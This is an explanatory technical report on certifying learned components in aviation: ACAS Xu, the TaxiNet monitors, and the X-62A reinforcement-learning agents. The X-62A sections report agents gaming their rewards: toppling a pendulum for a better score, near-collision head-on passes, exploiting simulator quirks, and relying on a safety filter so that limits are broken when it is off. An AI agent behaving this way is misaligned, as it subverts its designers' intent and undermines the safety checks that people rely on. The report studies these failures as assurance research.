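Another way to handle network errors is to keep the table wherever the networks might go wrong. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* proposes a hybrid that combines networks with a conventional part called a safety net. In *ANITI DAYS 2023*, a presentation at a French AI institute, Pagetti (2023) describes the safety net as a backup for places where the networks do not reproduce the table well. According to Werner, the safety net consists of sparse lookup tables, and the hybrid loses none of the original table's information.

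The table makes this kind of check possible because it already contains the correct outputs. For an input between grid points, ACAS Xu uses the nearest one, so each point stands for a small cell of inputs that all get the same advisory. Engineers can use a verifier to check whether the network gives that advisory throughout the cell. If it does, they can delete the table entry; otherwise they keep it. The difficult cells are likely to be where the advisory changes, because the network's boundary between advisories will not follow the cell edges exactly.

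A rough calculation suggests that this approach would still save memory. If the networks disagreed with the table in 2 per cent of states, as the first large one did, engineers would have to keep 2.4 million entries. At five scores of 4 bytes each, these would take up 48 megabytes, well below the 120-megabyte target. The real figure would depend on how many cells the verifier failed to prove, including some where the network was correct.

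Unlike a run-time monitor, the safety net requires no judgement during the flight, because engineers decide beforehand which inputs go to the network and which to the table. However, the hybrid can be no safer than the table, and it copies any mistakes in the table. It also loses the occasional improvement the network makes on the table. In one simulated encounter, Julian and colleagues found that their network alerted seven seconds earlier than the table and avoided a near mid-air collision.

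A regulator would also need to see how such results together make a case for approval. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* presents reusable argument patterns, based on the standard that EUROCAE and SAE are drafting, and applies them to ACAS Xu.

### Specifying the domain of the proof

Each of these proofs depends on the set of inputs it covers, which should match the operational design domain (ODD). Werner drew up an ODD for the horizontal networks in PYCASX, a related but different set of networks. Werner's ODD has 16 attributes, including the type of aircraft, both speeds, how fast the drone can turn and how long the pilot takes to react. An earlier ODD for ACAS Xu, from the MLEAP research consortium, has only six, all ranges for the networks' numerical inputs.

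Werner criticises the MLEAP version for leaving out units, among other things. The criticism is fair, as Werner's own description of that ODD shows. It gives speeds of up to 1,200 feet per minute (about 12 knots), whereas Bak and Tran give the upper limit as 1,200 feet per second (about 710 knots).

A counterexample counts only if it falls within the ODD's limits. Werner's ODD limits both aircraft to 600 knots. If the same limit applied to the ACAS Xu prototype, it would exclude the first three of Bak and Tran's encounters, but not the one at 66 and 231 knots. Excluding an encounter from the ODD doesn't stop it from happening, so something still has to detect the fast intruder and decide what the drone should do instead.

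Werner's ODD sets the pilot's reaction time and the GPS error to zero, as earlier research did. An actual pilot would therefore be outside the domain. At the closing speed in Bak and Tran's first encounter, a five-second delay would use up almost 6,000 feet. The ODD also leaves most of the data distributions blank, because developers can fill them in only after collecting the data.

Werner acknowledges that the table format cannot express a condition that links two attributes. That could be a problem for collision avoidance, where the risk depends heavily on how the drone's speed compares with the intruder's. Engineers might want to restrict the system to drones at least half as fast as the intruder, but the format only lets them set a separate range for each speed.

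### Camera images and missing properties

The ACAS Xu networks are unusually easy to verify because they have only five inputs. If each input could take 100 values, there would be 10 billion combinations, which could feasibly all be tested. A network that takes a small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs. With 256 shades per pixel, the number of possible images has about 24,000 digits, so testing the network on all of them is impossible.

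Methods like Reluplex don't list every input, but image networks also have far more than 300 units, so there are more places where the method may have to split the problem into cases. Researchers are trying to extend the method. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, and still cites the ACAS Xu success as a sign that the approach could work on real networks.

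Faster computers and better algorithms may make it possible to verify larger networks, but engineers would still have to specify the property to prove. For ACAS Xu, they can write "the intruder is straight ahead and approaching" as limits on a few numbers, and the table gives the right answer for every state. Nobody can write "there is a runway in this picture" as limits on pixel values, so researchers often prove robustness instead, for example that changing each pixel by up to two shades never changes the output. That proof can hold even if the output for the original image was wrong, and it doesn't cover a raindrop on the lens, which changes the pixels by far more than two shades.

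## TaxiNet: monitoring a camera-based taxiing network

Engineers working on neural networks that process camera images have relied more on simulation, statistics and run-time monitors than on proof. Many have tested these methods on TaxiNet, a neural network that Boeing developed to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a runway or taxiway. TaxiNet is a prototype and is not intended for deployment.

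Boeing built TaxiNet for Assured Autonomy, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The programme covered autonomous systems with learned components, and several of its teams analysed TaxiNet. One team, led by Collins Aerospace with Stanford University, the University of Minnesota and the Kestrel Institute, worked on taxiing first and then on collision avoidance.

### From camera image to steering

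A camera on the right wing faces forward and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image gives the network 216,000 numbers, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network. TaxiNet estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A conventional controller converts these estimates into a steering angle, the aircraft moves, and the next image shows its new position.

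This closed loop can recover from an occasional bad estimate, because a good one follows a fraction of a second later. A persistent error does more harm. If the network always estimates the aircraft's position as two metres too far left, the controller will steer the aircraft to a line two metres right of the centreline and hold it there. The network will then output zero, as if the aircraft were centred.

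### Searching for failures in a simulator

Falsification is an automated search for conditions in which a system breaks a stated requirement. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to TaxiNet using the VerifAI toolkit, which set up test runs in the flight simulator X-Plane. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they couldn't guess the gaps in the training data in advance.

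The team varied the aircraft's position along and across the runway, its heading, the cloud type, the amount of rain and the time of day. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Because the tests could start up to 8 metres off the line, the team gave the aircraft 10 seconds to get within 1.5 metres, and it then had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

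In about 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement 55.2 per cent of the time and left the runway 9.1 per cent of the time. The researchers plotted the results against each condition and found three main causes:

- TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning.
- It veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings.
- On clear afternoons its performance was erratic, although the images were bright.

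The team traced the third result to the aircraft's own shadow, which entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then always met the requirement, so the fault lay in the network rather than the controller.

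The team retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the training set the same size:

| Version | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra images near the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Spreading the conditions evenly greatly reduced runway departures without using more images. The last version did better at the intersection, but it still usually strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other two retrained versions along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the team trained the randomly retrained network further with added intersection images, and its success rate fell from 82 to 73 per cent. Fixing a known failure in a learned component can therefore cause new ones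 elsewhere, so engineers need to repeat all the tests after each retraining.

Fremont and colleagues considered a 14 per cent failure rate clearly too high for a safety-critical system. By the 3/n rule, even 4,000 runs with no departures would have ruled out only rates above about 1 in 1,300 runs. The results also depend on how closely X-Plane's images resemble real ones. For example, the simulator seemed to draw no rain at settings below about 25 per cent, so the team tested only with no rain or with settings at or above that level, which left out drizzle.

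### Calculating the risk over a whole taxi run

Fremont and colleagues searched for failures, but a safety assessment must also establish how likely they are. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) calculates the probability that TaxiNet would take an aircraft off the taxiway or turn it more than 35 degrees from the centreline. The analysis replaces the camera and network with a table of error rates, so the size of the network doesn't matter.

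The aircraft's position was divided into five zones across the taxiway and its heading into three: straight, left and right. TaxiNet was run on 11,108 images from Boeing to count how often it chose the correct zone. When the aircraft was heading straight, the network was correct in 4,748 of 7,035 images (67.5 per cent). It was correct 95.7 per cent of the time when the aircraft was heading left but only 51.6 per cent when it was heading right, possibly because of where the camera was mounted.

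They used these rates to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Suppose the aircraft is in the outermost zone on the right and heading further right, so it needs to turn left. The published error rates imply a 9 per cent chance that the network reports it as centred and straight, and an 8 per cent chance that it reports it as on the right but heading left. In both cases the controller goes straight ahead, so the chance of leaving the taxiway in the next step is about 17 per cent. A computer adds up such probabilities over every possible path that starts from the centreline.

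The team also tested a run-time guard, a set of rules that check the network's internal values for patterns that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and it aborts after a set number of failures in a row (ten in the published code). About 82 per cent of the images passed. On those images, the network's heading accuracy was 76 per cent, compared with 70 per cent without the guard. The guard also reduced the calculated risk of leaving the taxiway.

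These calculations assume that the images are independent samples and that conditions in service match those in the data. The second assumption is a serious weakness. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the Boeing images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25 per cent on the bright images and 53.87 per cent on the dark ones.

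They then calculated the worst-case probability that an aircraft would stray too far from the centreline over 40 time steps, given at least a 90 per cent chance that it started centred and straight. It was 3.0 per cent in bright light, 55.1 per cent in the dark and 30.7 per cent with all the images pooled. The pooled figure is wrong for both conditions, since it is about ten times the figure for bright light and little more than half the figure for the dark.

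Watson and colleagues also found a way to bound the risk when nobody knows in what order the light will change. Suppose that, from any permitted starting condition, each stretch of taxiing has at most a probability ε of failure, and that every successful stretch ends in a permitted starting condition for the next. The probability of failure over k stretches is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

If ε is 1 per cent, the chance of failure over ten stretches is at most 9.6 per cent, whatever the order of bright and dark stretches. But someone must choose which conditions to separate. If the data contain no images of snow, splitting them by brightness will not show how the network behaves in snow.

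### Comparing the network with other sensors

With error rates this high, TaxiNet needs a system that intervenes when its estimate is wrong. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), by Darren Cofer and colleagues at Collins, describes one. The system follows the same monitor-and-recovery design as Auto GCAS, but it recovers by slowing or stopping the aircraft.

According to the Collins Aerospace slides, engineers can place monitors at four points: on the network's inputs, its internal state, its outputs, or the state of the whole aircraft. Three monitors in the taxiing system estimated the aircraft's offset from the centreline by conventional means. One added up the velocities measured by GPS, another detected the centreline in camera images with ordinary image processing, and the third used accelerations from the inertial sensors. The system used the estimate with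 the least uncertainty. A fourth monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the training data, and the system relied partly on this check to determine when it could resume normal taxiing after an intervention.

If the predicted stopping position was too far from the centreline, the system commanded the aircraft to slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft stops on the runway less often. Collins used formal specifications to generate the software that chose between monitors and issued these commands, with a proof that the software was correct.

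The team deliberately tested the system with badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and used to taxi at four in the afternoon, while another was trained on afternoon images and used to taxi at noon. In the demonstrations, the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the demonstrations are too few to show how often it would fail.

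The three position monitors are not fully independent. A GPS velocity error of 0.05 metres per second makes the GPS monitor's position drift by 1.5 metres in 30 seconds. Collins therefore used the image-processing monitor to reset the GPS position, but a shadow or worn paint that causes an image-processing error could then corrupt both. The inertial monitor also drifts. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of two metres in 20 seconds, so this monitor can only cover short gaps.

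The GPS monitor was the preferred source, but an aircraft that has GPS may not need TaxiNet. The network would be most useful where GPS is unavailable, and there the system would have to rely on the weaker monitors.

### Checking whether an image is familiar

When no other sensor measures the same quantity, engineers can check whether the network's input resembles its training data. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each image is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. One common type uses an autoencoder, a second network trained to compress an image to a few numbers and then rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on clear runways usually rebuilds a snow-covered runway poorly, so the difference between the original and rebuilt images can serve as the score.

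Conformal prediction gives engineers a principled way to set the threshold. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes monitors that combine it with autoencoders and similar models, which his group at Vanderbilt University evaluated on airport images, among other data. The basic method has three steps:

1. Engineers set aside some normal images that they did not use in training, and calculate a score for each.
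2. In operation, the monitor calculates the new image's score and counts how many of the stored scores are at least as high.
3. It adds one to this count, divides by the number of stored images plus one, and raises an alarm if the result is below a chosen limit.

For example, if 4 of 999 stored images score at least as high as the new one, the result is 5/1,000, or 0.5 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the result is below it and the monitor raises an alarm. When the new image comes from the same distribution as the stored ones, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent, whatever scoring method the engineers chose. The method gives no such guarantee about how many dangerous images the monitor will catch, because that depends on the score.

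The network can also handle an unusual image correctly. Fremont and colleagues found that tyre marks on the runway had a negligible effect on TaxiNet, though a detector might well flag them as unusual. Conversely, a network can perform badly on a kind of image it was trained on. Even the version of TaxiNet trained with extra images of the runway intersection strayed there.

### False alarms in successive images

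With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a monitor that checks ten camera images a second would raise a false alarm about every 10 seconds, or 30 times in a five-minute taxi. One remedy is to act only after three alarms in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the system would act on a false alarm about once in 28 hours of taxiing.

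But successive images are nearly identical, so a shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another in the next image. Suppose the overall rate is still 1 per cent, but each false alarm has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. False alarms then come in runs of ten images on average, with a new run about every 100 seconds, and 81 per cent (0.9²) of runs last for at least three images. The monitor would wrongly intervene about every two minutes, roughly 800 times as often as if false alarms were independent.

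The same problem affects the run-time guard that Păsăreanu and colleagues tested. They calculated that the aircraft would very rarely have to abort. If 17.9 per cent of images fail the check and the images are independent, the chance that ten in a row fail is about 3 in 100 million. If each failure has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, that chance rises to about 7 per cent.

Engineers can measure this persistence on recorded taxi runs, but not on shuffled images. They can also combine monitors that tend to give false alarms for different reasons, or they can limit the harm a false alarm causes. Slowing down briefly every two minutes would be a nuisance, but a full stop on an active runway could be dangerous.

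### Estimating confidence that the aircraft is in the right place

Another way to handle uncertain images is to combine evidence over time and calculate the probability that the aircraft is where it should be. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, call this probability an assurance measure. For taxiing, it was the probability that the aircraft was within two metres of the centreline.

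Their earlier *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019) had estimated only the uncertainty in the network's offset estimate. But an aircraft can stray even if the network's estimates are accurate, for instance if the controller reacts badly. The 2020 version therefore modelled the whole system. Its inputs were the camera image, the network's latest estimates, the output of an out-of-distribution detector and the aircraft's probable position a moment earlier. From these it calculated the probability that the aircraft was in each of nine zones across the runway, and predicted how those probabilities would change over the next two seconds. If the probability of being more than two metres off the line reached 30 per cent, the model no longer counted the aircraft as safely on course. The system used the measure to decide whether to continue, slow down or stop.

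The researchers built the model from about 37,000 simulated images and tested it in conditions that neither the model nor the network had been trained on. Under an overcast sky at 12.15 pm, one network trained only in clear weather detected just 1 per cent of the cases in which the aircraft was more than two metres off the line. The assurance measure detected 99 per cent of them, but it also raised false alarms in 20 per cent of the cases in which the aircraft was within that limit. In clear weather at 11.45 am, the assurance measure detected 80 per cent of the deviations beyond the limit, compared with the network's 20 per cent.

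Taken literally, the 30 per cent rule would let the aircraft continue even when the model was completely uncertain of its position. Asaadi and colleagues designed the model to spread its probability evenly across the nine zones when its inputs were unlike its data. Only two of those zones lie beyond the two-metre limit, so complete uncertainty would give a 22 per cent probability of being outside it. The researchers also took the risk of leaving the runway into account when converting the measure into commands, which may have covered this case, but engineers still need to test what a confidence measure does when it has no useful information.

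He and Schumann, at NASA's Ames Research Center, are trying to connect this kind of work to certification. They combine statistical analysis of a centreline-tracking network with run-time monitoring, and relate the results to the assurance objectives in EASA's guidelines for machine learning.

### Cofer's argument about unknown unknowns

Each of these monitors targets a problem that somebody anticipated, such as an unusual image or a deviation from the centreline. Cofer's 2022 talk on machine learning and unknown unknowns concerned behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. In a learned component, such behaviour may come from the training data, so there may be no stray code to find. If the training data lack a condition, test data collected in the same way will probably lack it too.

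*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) divides the search for unintended behaviour into three questions. Generalisation concerns inputs inside the ODD but between the training examples. Stability concerns whether a small disturbance to an input can cause a large change in the output. Robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the ODD. Cofer thinks engineers may be able to answer all three for a network with a few numerical inputs, using formal methods or extremely dense testing. He does not think complex vision networks can meet these objectives yet.

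For those networks, Cofer proposes accepting that surprises may remain and using the architecture to stop them from affecting safety. A monitor that measures the aircraft's distance from the centreline can detect a deviation without identifying its cause, which could be a shadow, a missing line or something nobody has considered.

The argument is convincing for hazards that engineers can define and measure, but weaker for unexpected ones. Asaadi and colleagues left obstacles out of their assurance measure, so an aircraft perfectly centred on the runway would get a high score even with a vehicle parked in front of it. Collins also asked in its 2020 slides whether engineers can always define a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. They can for steering along a painted line, but a monitor for a network that recognises obstacles might need to recognise obstacles itself.

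Cofer also suggests measuring a training set's completeness by the scenarios it covers instead of the pixels. VerifAI's six conditions are a small example. Shadow was not one of them, but the search exposed the problem because the simulator rendered shadows realistically. The search would have missed the effect of anything the simulator does not render, such as dirt on the lens.

### The collision-avoidance flight test

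The second phase of the Collins work applied the same idea in flight. Cofer presented results from a then-recent flight demonstration in the same 2022 talk. Miller and colleagues cite the team's paper on the demonstration, *Flight test of a collision avoidance neural network with run-time assurance*.

The demonstration used two aircraft, one of which acted as the intruder and broadcast its position by radio. When the test aircraft received an alert, a neural network planned a route around the intruder, and a conventional backup planner produced a second route. The run-time assurance software predicted the paths of both aircraft and checked whether the network's route would keep them far enough apart. If not, the software could select the backup route.

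Cofer's slides show encounters from various directions, a moving storm cell as an extra obstacle, and a deliberately defective network. In another case, the system replanned to extend the period over which it could check for conflicts. A monitor like this could also help with the Boeing collision-avoidance network that did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. It would compare the predicted paths, so nobody would need to know about that defect beforehand, though at that distance there might be no safe plan left.

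The safety argument relies on assumptions about how the intruder will fly. If the intruder turns unexpectedly, the prediction may be wrong for both the network's plan and the backup. The demonstration brings run-time assurance of a learned planner to flight testing. However, crews in a planned test know roughly what the other aircraft will do, so the demonstration does not provide the failure rate needed to approve routine use.

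### When the inputs look normal but the aircraft has changed

Out-of-distribution detectors flag unusual inputs, but a system can also become unsafe when its response to the same commands changes. In *Detection of Unknown-Unknowns in Human-in-Loop Human-in-Plant Systems*, Maity, Banerjee and Gupta (2023) say that unpredictable human behaviour and wear from regular use lead to situations that designers did not account for. They propose modelling the user and the machine together.

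*Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* (2026) defines unknown unknowns more narrowly, as new situations in which the system's dynamics change while its data still look normal. The paper argues that existing anomaly detectors for sensor readings over time are poorly suited to such cases because they detect shifts in the data. Most of the usual test datasets contain such a shift, so they can't show whether a detector would detect a change in dynamics alone. The paper introduces eight benchmarks whose training data include unusual inputs but no changes in dynamics, and whose test data include both.

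If one degree of steering normally turns a taxiing aircraft at one degree per second, a worn steering linkage that halves the response would turn it at half a degree per second. The camera images would look ordinary, and TaxiNet's estimates might still be correct. The steering angle and the turn rate would each be common values, so only the relation between them would have changed. The controller might hide the fault for a while by steering twice as far, until a sharp turn required more steering than the aircraft has.

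A monitor could detect this by continually dividing the turn rate by the steering angle and comparing the result with the expected value of one. The change in the data appears only when the command and the response are compared over time, so a detector that checks each camera image separately would miss the fault, however well engineers had set its threshold.

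## The X-62A test aircraft: flying agents trained by reinforcement learning

TaxiNet only estimates an aircraft's position, and conventional software steers it. Since December 2022, the US Air Force has also let learned components fly a fighter through hard turns and mock dogfights. Developers trained these components by reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for the results. Training adjusts the agent to maximise its total reward.

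### Why reinforcement learning is harder to assure

Reinforcement learning supplies no correct answer for each situation, whereas an engineer who trains a network on labelled images can check each label and count how many images show rain or dusk. The reward has to represent what the designers want, and an agent may learn to earn it through behaviour they don't want.

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem for an agent that balances a pendulum. The agent loses points when the pendulum leans or moves, and for the effort it uses, and the run ends if the pendulum leans too far. A fairly good agent might lose 0.1 points a step for the full 200 steps, scoring −20. An agent that lets the pendulum topple in five steps, losing 1 point in each, would get a better score of −5. The researchers avoided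 this by adding 5 points for every step, which would change the two scores to 980 and 20.

Writing a good reward for a dogfight is much harder. In 2020, an agent from Heron Systems won DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between simulated F-16s, and beat a human F-16 pilot 5–0. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, the agent won its early rounds by flying straight at its opponent, firing, and veering off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. In training flights, human pilots normally have to stay 500 feet apart and may not face each other directly. If the reward for a kill exceeds the penalty for a near miss, an agent has no incentive to keep that distance.

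*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one finalist's agent, which switches between several policies (learned rules for choosing actions), each specialised for part of a fight. Testers can examine the smaller policies separately, but the designers have more rewards to get right.

An agent's own choices also determine which situations it meets. Heron's agent sought out head-on passes at 100 feet. Recordings of ordinary training flights would contain few of these, so a test set based on those recordings would have missed the agent's usual behaviour.

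The agent may also learn to exploit errors in the simulator. If a simulated wing produces slightly too much lift at one extreme angle, an agent that practises millions of fights can come to rely on the extra lift, even though a human pilot may never notice it. DARPA's programme manager suspected something similar at the trials, telling The Next Web that the agent might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" (*An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight*, 2020). The agent also had perfect information about its opponent, which no real sensor provides.

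### The X-62A and its dogfights

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, California, has used for more than two decades to test different flight control systems. An upgrade in 2022 gave it enough computing power to run learned agents, and DARPA used it for its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme.

The first agents flew in early December 2022. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulated results. By September 2023, the aircraft was flying dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The test team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, with the two aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (1.1 seconds apart, if that was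 their closing speed).

Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports totals of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. According to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024), the 21 flights took place before the dogfights began. The official programme update, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), supports Kohler's account. The Air Force has classified the results of the dogfights.

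Safety pilots on board never had to switch the agent off during the dogfights. However, 21 flights without a takeover can rule out only rates above about one takeover in seven flights (by the 3/n rule, at 95% confidence). Even that limit assumes the software stayed the same, but it changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight.

### What protected the aircraft from the agent

The 2022 upgrade did not change the X-62A control system's own limits, which date from the late 1990s. The system monitors more than 200 of them to keep the aircraft within a safe range of flight. According to The Air Current, when the aircraft approaches a limit, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. This is run-time assurance in which a person completes the recovery. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that things still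 seem to be going wrong for a moment after a trip, and then slowly improve.

Such limits keep one aircraft flying safely but don't necessarily keep it away from another. To keep aircraft apart, the team used training rules, including minimum distances between aircraft and zones in which an agent may fire. Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, says in *Autonomy for the World* that the crew would stop the exercise below 10,000 feet or within 1,000 feet of another aircraft. At the closing speed above, the aircraft would cover 1,000 feet in about 0.6 seconds, too little time for a pilot to react. In a head-on pass, the agent therefore has to be on a course to miss the other aircraft well before it reaches the 1,000-foot limit.

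Developers can write a rule like this into the reward as a penalty, but the agent may still score higher by breaking it. If a win earns 100 points and breaking the rule loses 10, the agent gets a higher expected score by breaking the rule whenever that raises its chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. A larger penalty discourages violations but may make the agent too cautious to fight. Overt Defense reports that the early simulations had no rule against exceeding the F-16's structural limits, and that the team added such rules shortly before the live flights. The programme update describes this work as coming "in advance of formal verification methods", so the evidence that agents obeyed the rules came from tests rather than formal proof.

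Before each agent flew, its developers tested it in simulation and then on the aircraft's hardware on the ground. As a measure of fighting skill, Shield AI expected an agent to win more than 90 per cent of the fights it started with an advantage and lose fewer than 10 per cent of those it started on the defensive. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory separately monitored safety and training rules in the software before a flight.

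The pilots could switch the agent off at any time. This safeguard works well against a slow drift or a strange manoeuvre at high altitude. It is much weaker in a nose-to-nose pass, because if a pilot took one second to react, the aircraft would close 1,760 of the 2,000 feet between them.

### Where flight and simulation differed

Shield AI says simulation does not exactly match real flight. During early test flights, pilots found its agent too aggressive when closing in for a gunshot and suggested a rule that tied closing speed to distance. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved in the next tests.

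Such a rule can have the same form as a control barrier function, with the permitted speed falling as the distance shrinks. A filter running in flight blocks every command that breaks the rule, but an agent that has learned the rule in training may still break it in a situation it has not practised.

A later project, Have Remy, looked for a way to train agents to cope with these differences. Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents to evade missiles in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random. An agent trained on many slightly wrong versions of an aircraft can't depend on the quirks of any one of them, and the hope is that the real aircraft falls within the range they cover. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators. At least five flew on the X-62A in autumn 2025, in about half a dozen flights against simulated missiles.

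Most manoeuvres were as expected. But Aerospace America reports that one agent banked right and pushed the nose down to turn left, and the crew floated out of their seats in negative g. Pushing the nose down does turn an aircraft left if it is rolled far enough to the right, so the solution was correct but unusual. A reward that counted only escape from the missile would not have favoured the ordinary turn. Besides being uncomfortable, the manoeuvre matters because fighters can generally withstand less negative g than positive g.

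The participants agreed that the method had transferred from simulation to flight. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that the flights covered over 100 test points and that engineers corrected code and reloaded it within hours. The missiles were still simulated, so the flights tested the agents' ability to handle the real aircraft but not to recognise a real missile.

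### Training with and without a safety filter

Developers can leave a safety filter on while an agent trains so that it never crashes, but the agent may learn to rely on the filter. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents to find out how often this happens, using a pendulum and a simulated spacecraft that had to dock with another.

The spacecraft had a speed limit that fell as it approached, from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres. With the filter on, an agent can order full thrust all the way and let the filter do the braking. These are the docking results in two dimensions for one training algorithm and one type of filter:

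| How the agents trained | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violations per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for breaking a limit | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty when it intervened | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
| Filter, with its corrections recorded as the agent's own actions | 0% | 0% | 18 |

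The agents that trained with a filter and no penalty learned to dock but not to respect the speed limits. Without the filter, they docked almost as often but broke the limits about 155 times per run, which the success rate doesn't measure. A penalty cut the violations to about one per run, whether or not the agents had trained with a filter. The agents in the last row never docked, and they broke a limit at nearly every step of their short runs.

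The agents' dependence was more obvious with a filter that, like Auto GCAS, decides when to act by simulating the recovery. When agents trained with this filter and were not penalised for its interventions, they docked in 92 per cent of runs with it on and 34 per cent with it off. Penalising interventions narrowed the gap, to 73 per cent with the filter on and 46 per cent with it off. Agents trained in the same way from different random starts varied in whether they became dependent, so developers have to test each agent separately. The experiments assumed perfect sensors, and none involved an aircraft.

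Other researchers see adaptation to the filter as an advantage. *FAITH* (2026) reports that agents whose training did not account for the filter performed worse because they failed to adapt to it, and were also slightly less safe. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), removing the filter made a simulated quadrotor harder to keep steady, and the reward alone could not replace it. However, in *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), training took five times as long when the filter corrected actions, the agent was penalised for each correction, and every run began from a safe state.

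These findings are compatible if the filter will always fly with the agent, but the safety argument changes if the agent relies on the filter. If the agent needs correcting on every flight, the main channel's probability of failure in Littlewood and Rushby's bound is close to 1, so nearly all the safety has to come from the monitor. Testing agents with the filter off shows whether they depend on it.

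The X-62A's safety trips make it easier to notice when an agent relies on the safety system. A trip removes the agent from control and ends the test, whereas a filter that makes many small corrections can hide how often the agent is wrong.

### Real sensors and ordinary F-16s

The early X-62A flights left out much of what makes combat difficult. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, notes that the aircraft did not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries at the time.

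The Test Pilot School filled part of that gap in April 2026, when an agent on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to track a T-38 jet and fly to an intercept position. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. Even if all 27 succeeded, that would rule out only failure rates above about one in nine. In parallel tests that month, the school flew an agent from an outside developer and tested stronger safety rules for keeping an autonomous aircraft within user-set limits, according to the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026).

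The X-62A is the only aircraft of its kind, so the Air Force and DARPA have also converted a group of standard F-16s under a programme called VENOM. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown one of them at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida. A pilot on board can change between human and AI control with a switch, and the conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged. The announcement does not describe an equivalent of the X-62A's 200 safety trips. The next step is to test several agents at once in fights beyond visual range, where a pilot in the cockpit will find it harder to judge whether an agent's decision is sensible.

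### The crash of an uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force wants more than 1,000 uncrewed combat aircraft, with the first in operation by 2028 (Fortune, 2024). They will manoeuvre by themselves but take direction from pilots in other fighters. A prototype, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, crashed shortly after takeoff in California on 6 April 2026. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. General Atomics attributed the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity (*YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing*, 2026). The company changed the software, and flights resumed in late May.

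The published cause of the YFQ-42 mishap does not involve reinforcement learning. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, describes a new "non-linear inversion" autopilot that engineers program with the aircraft's limits. This type of autopilot uses a mathematical model of the aircraft to work backwards from the required motion to the control movement that should produce it.

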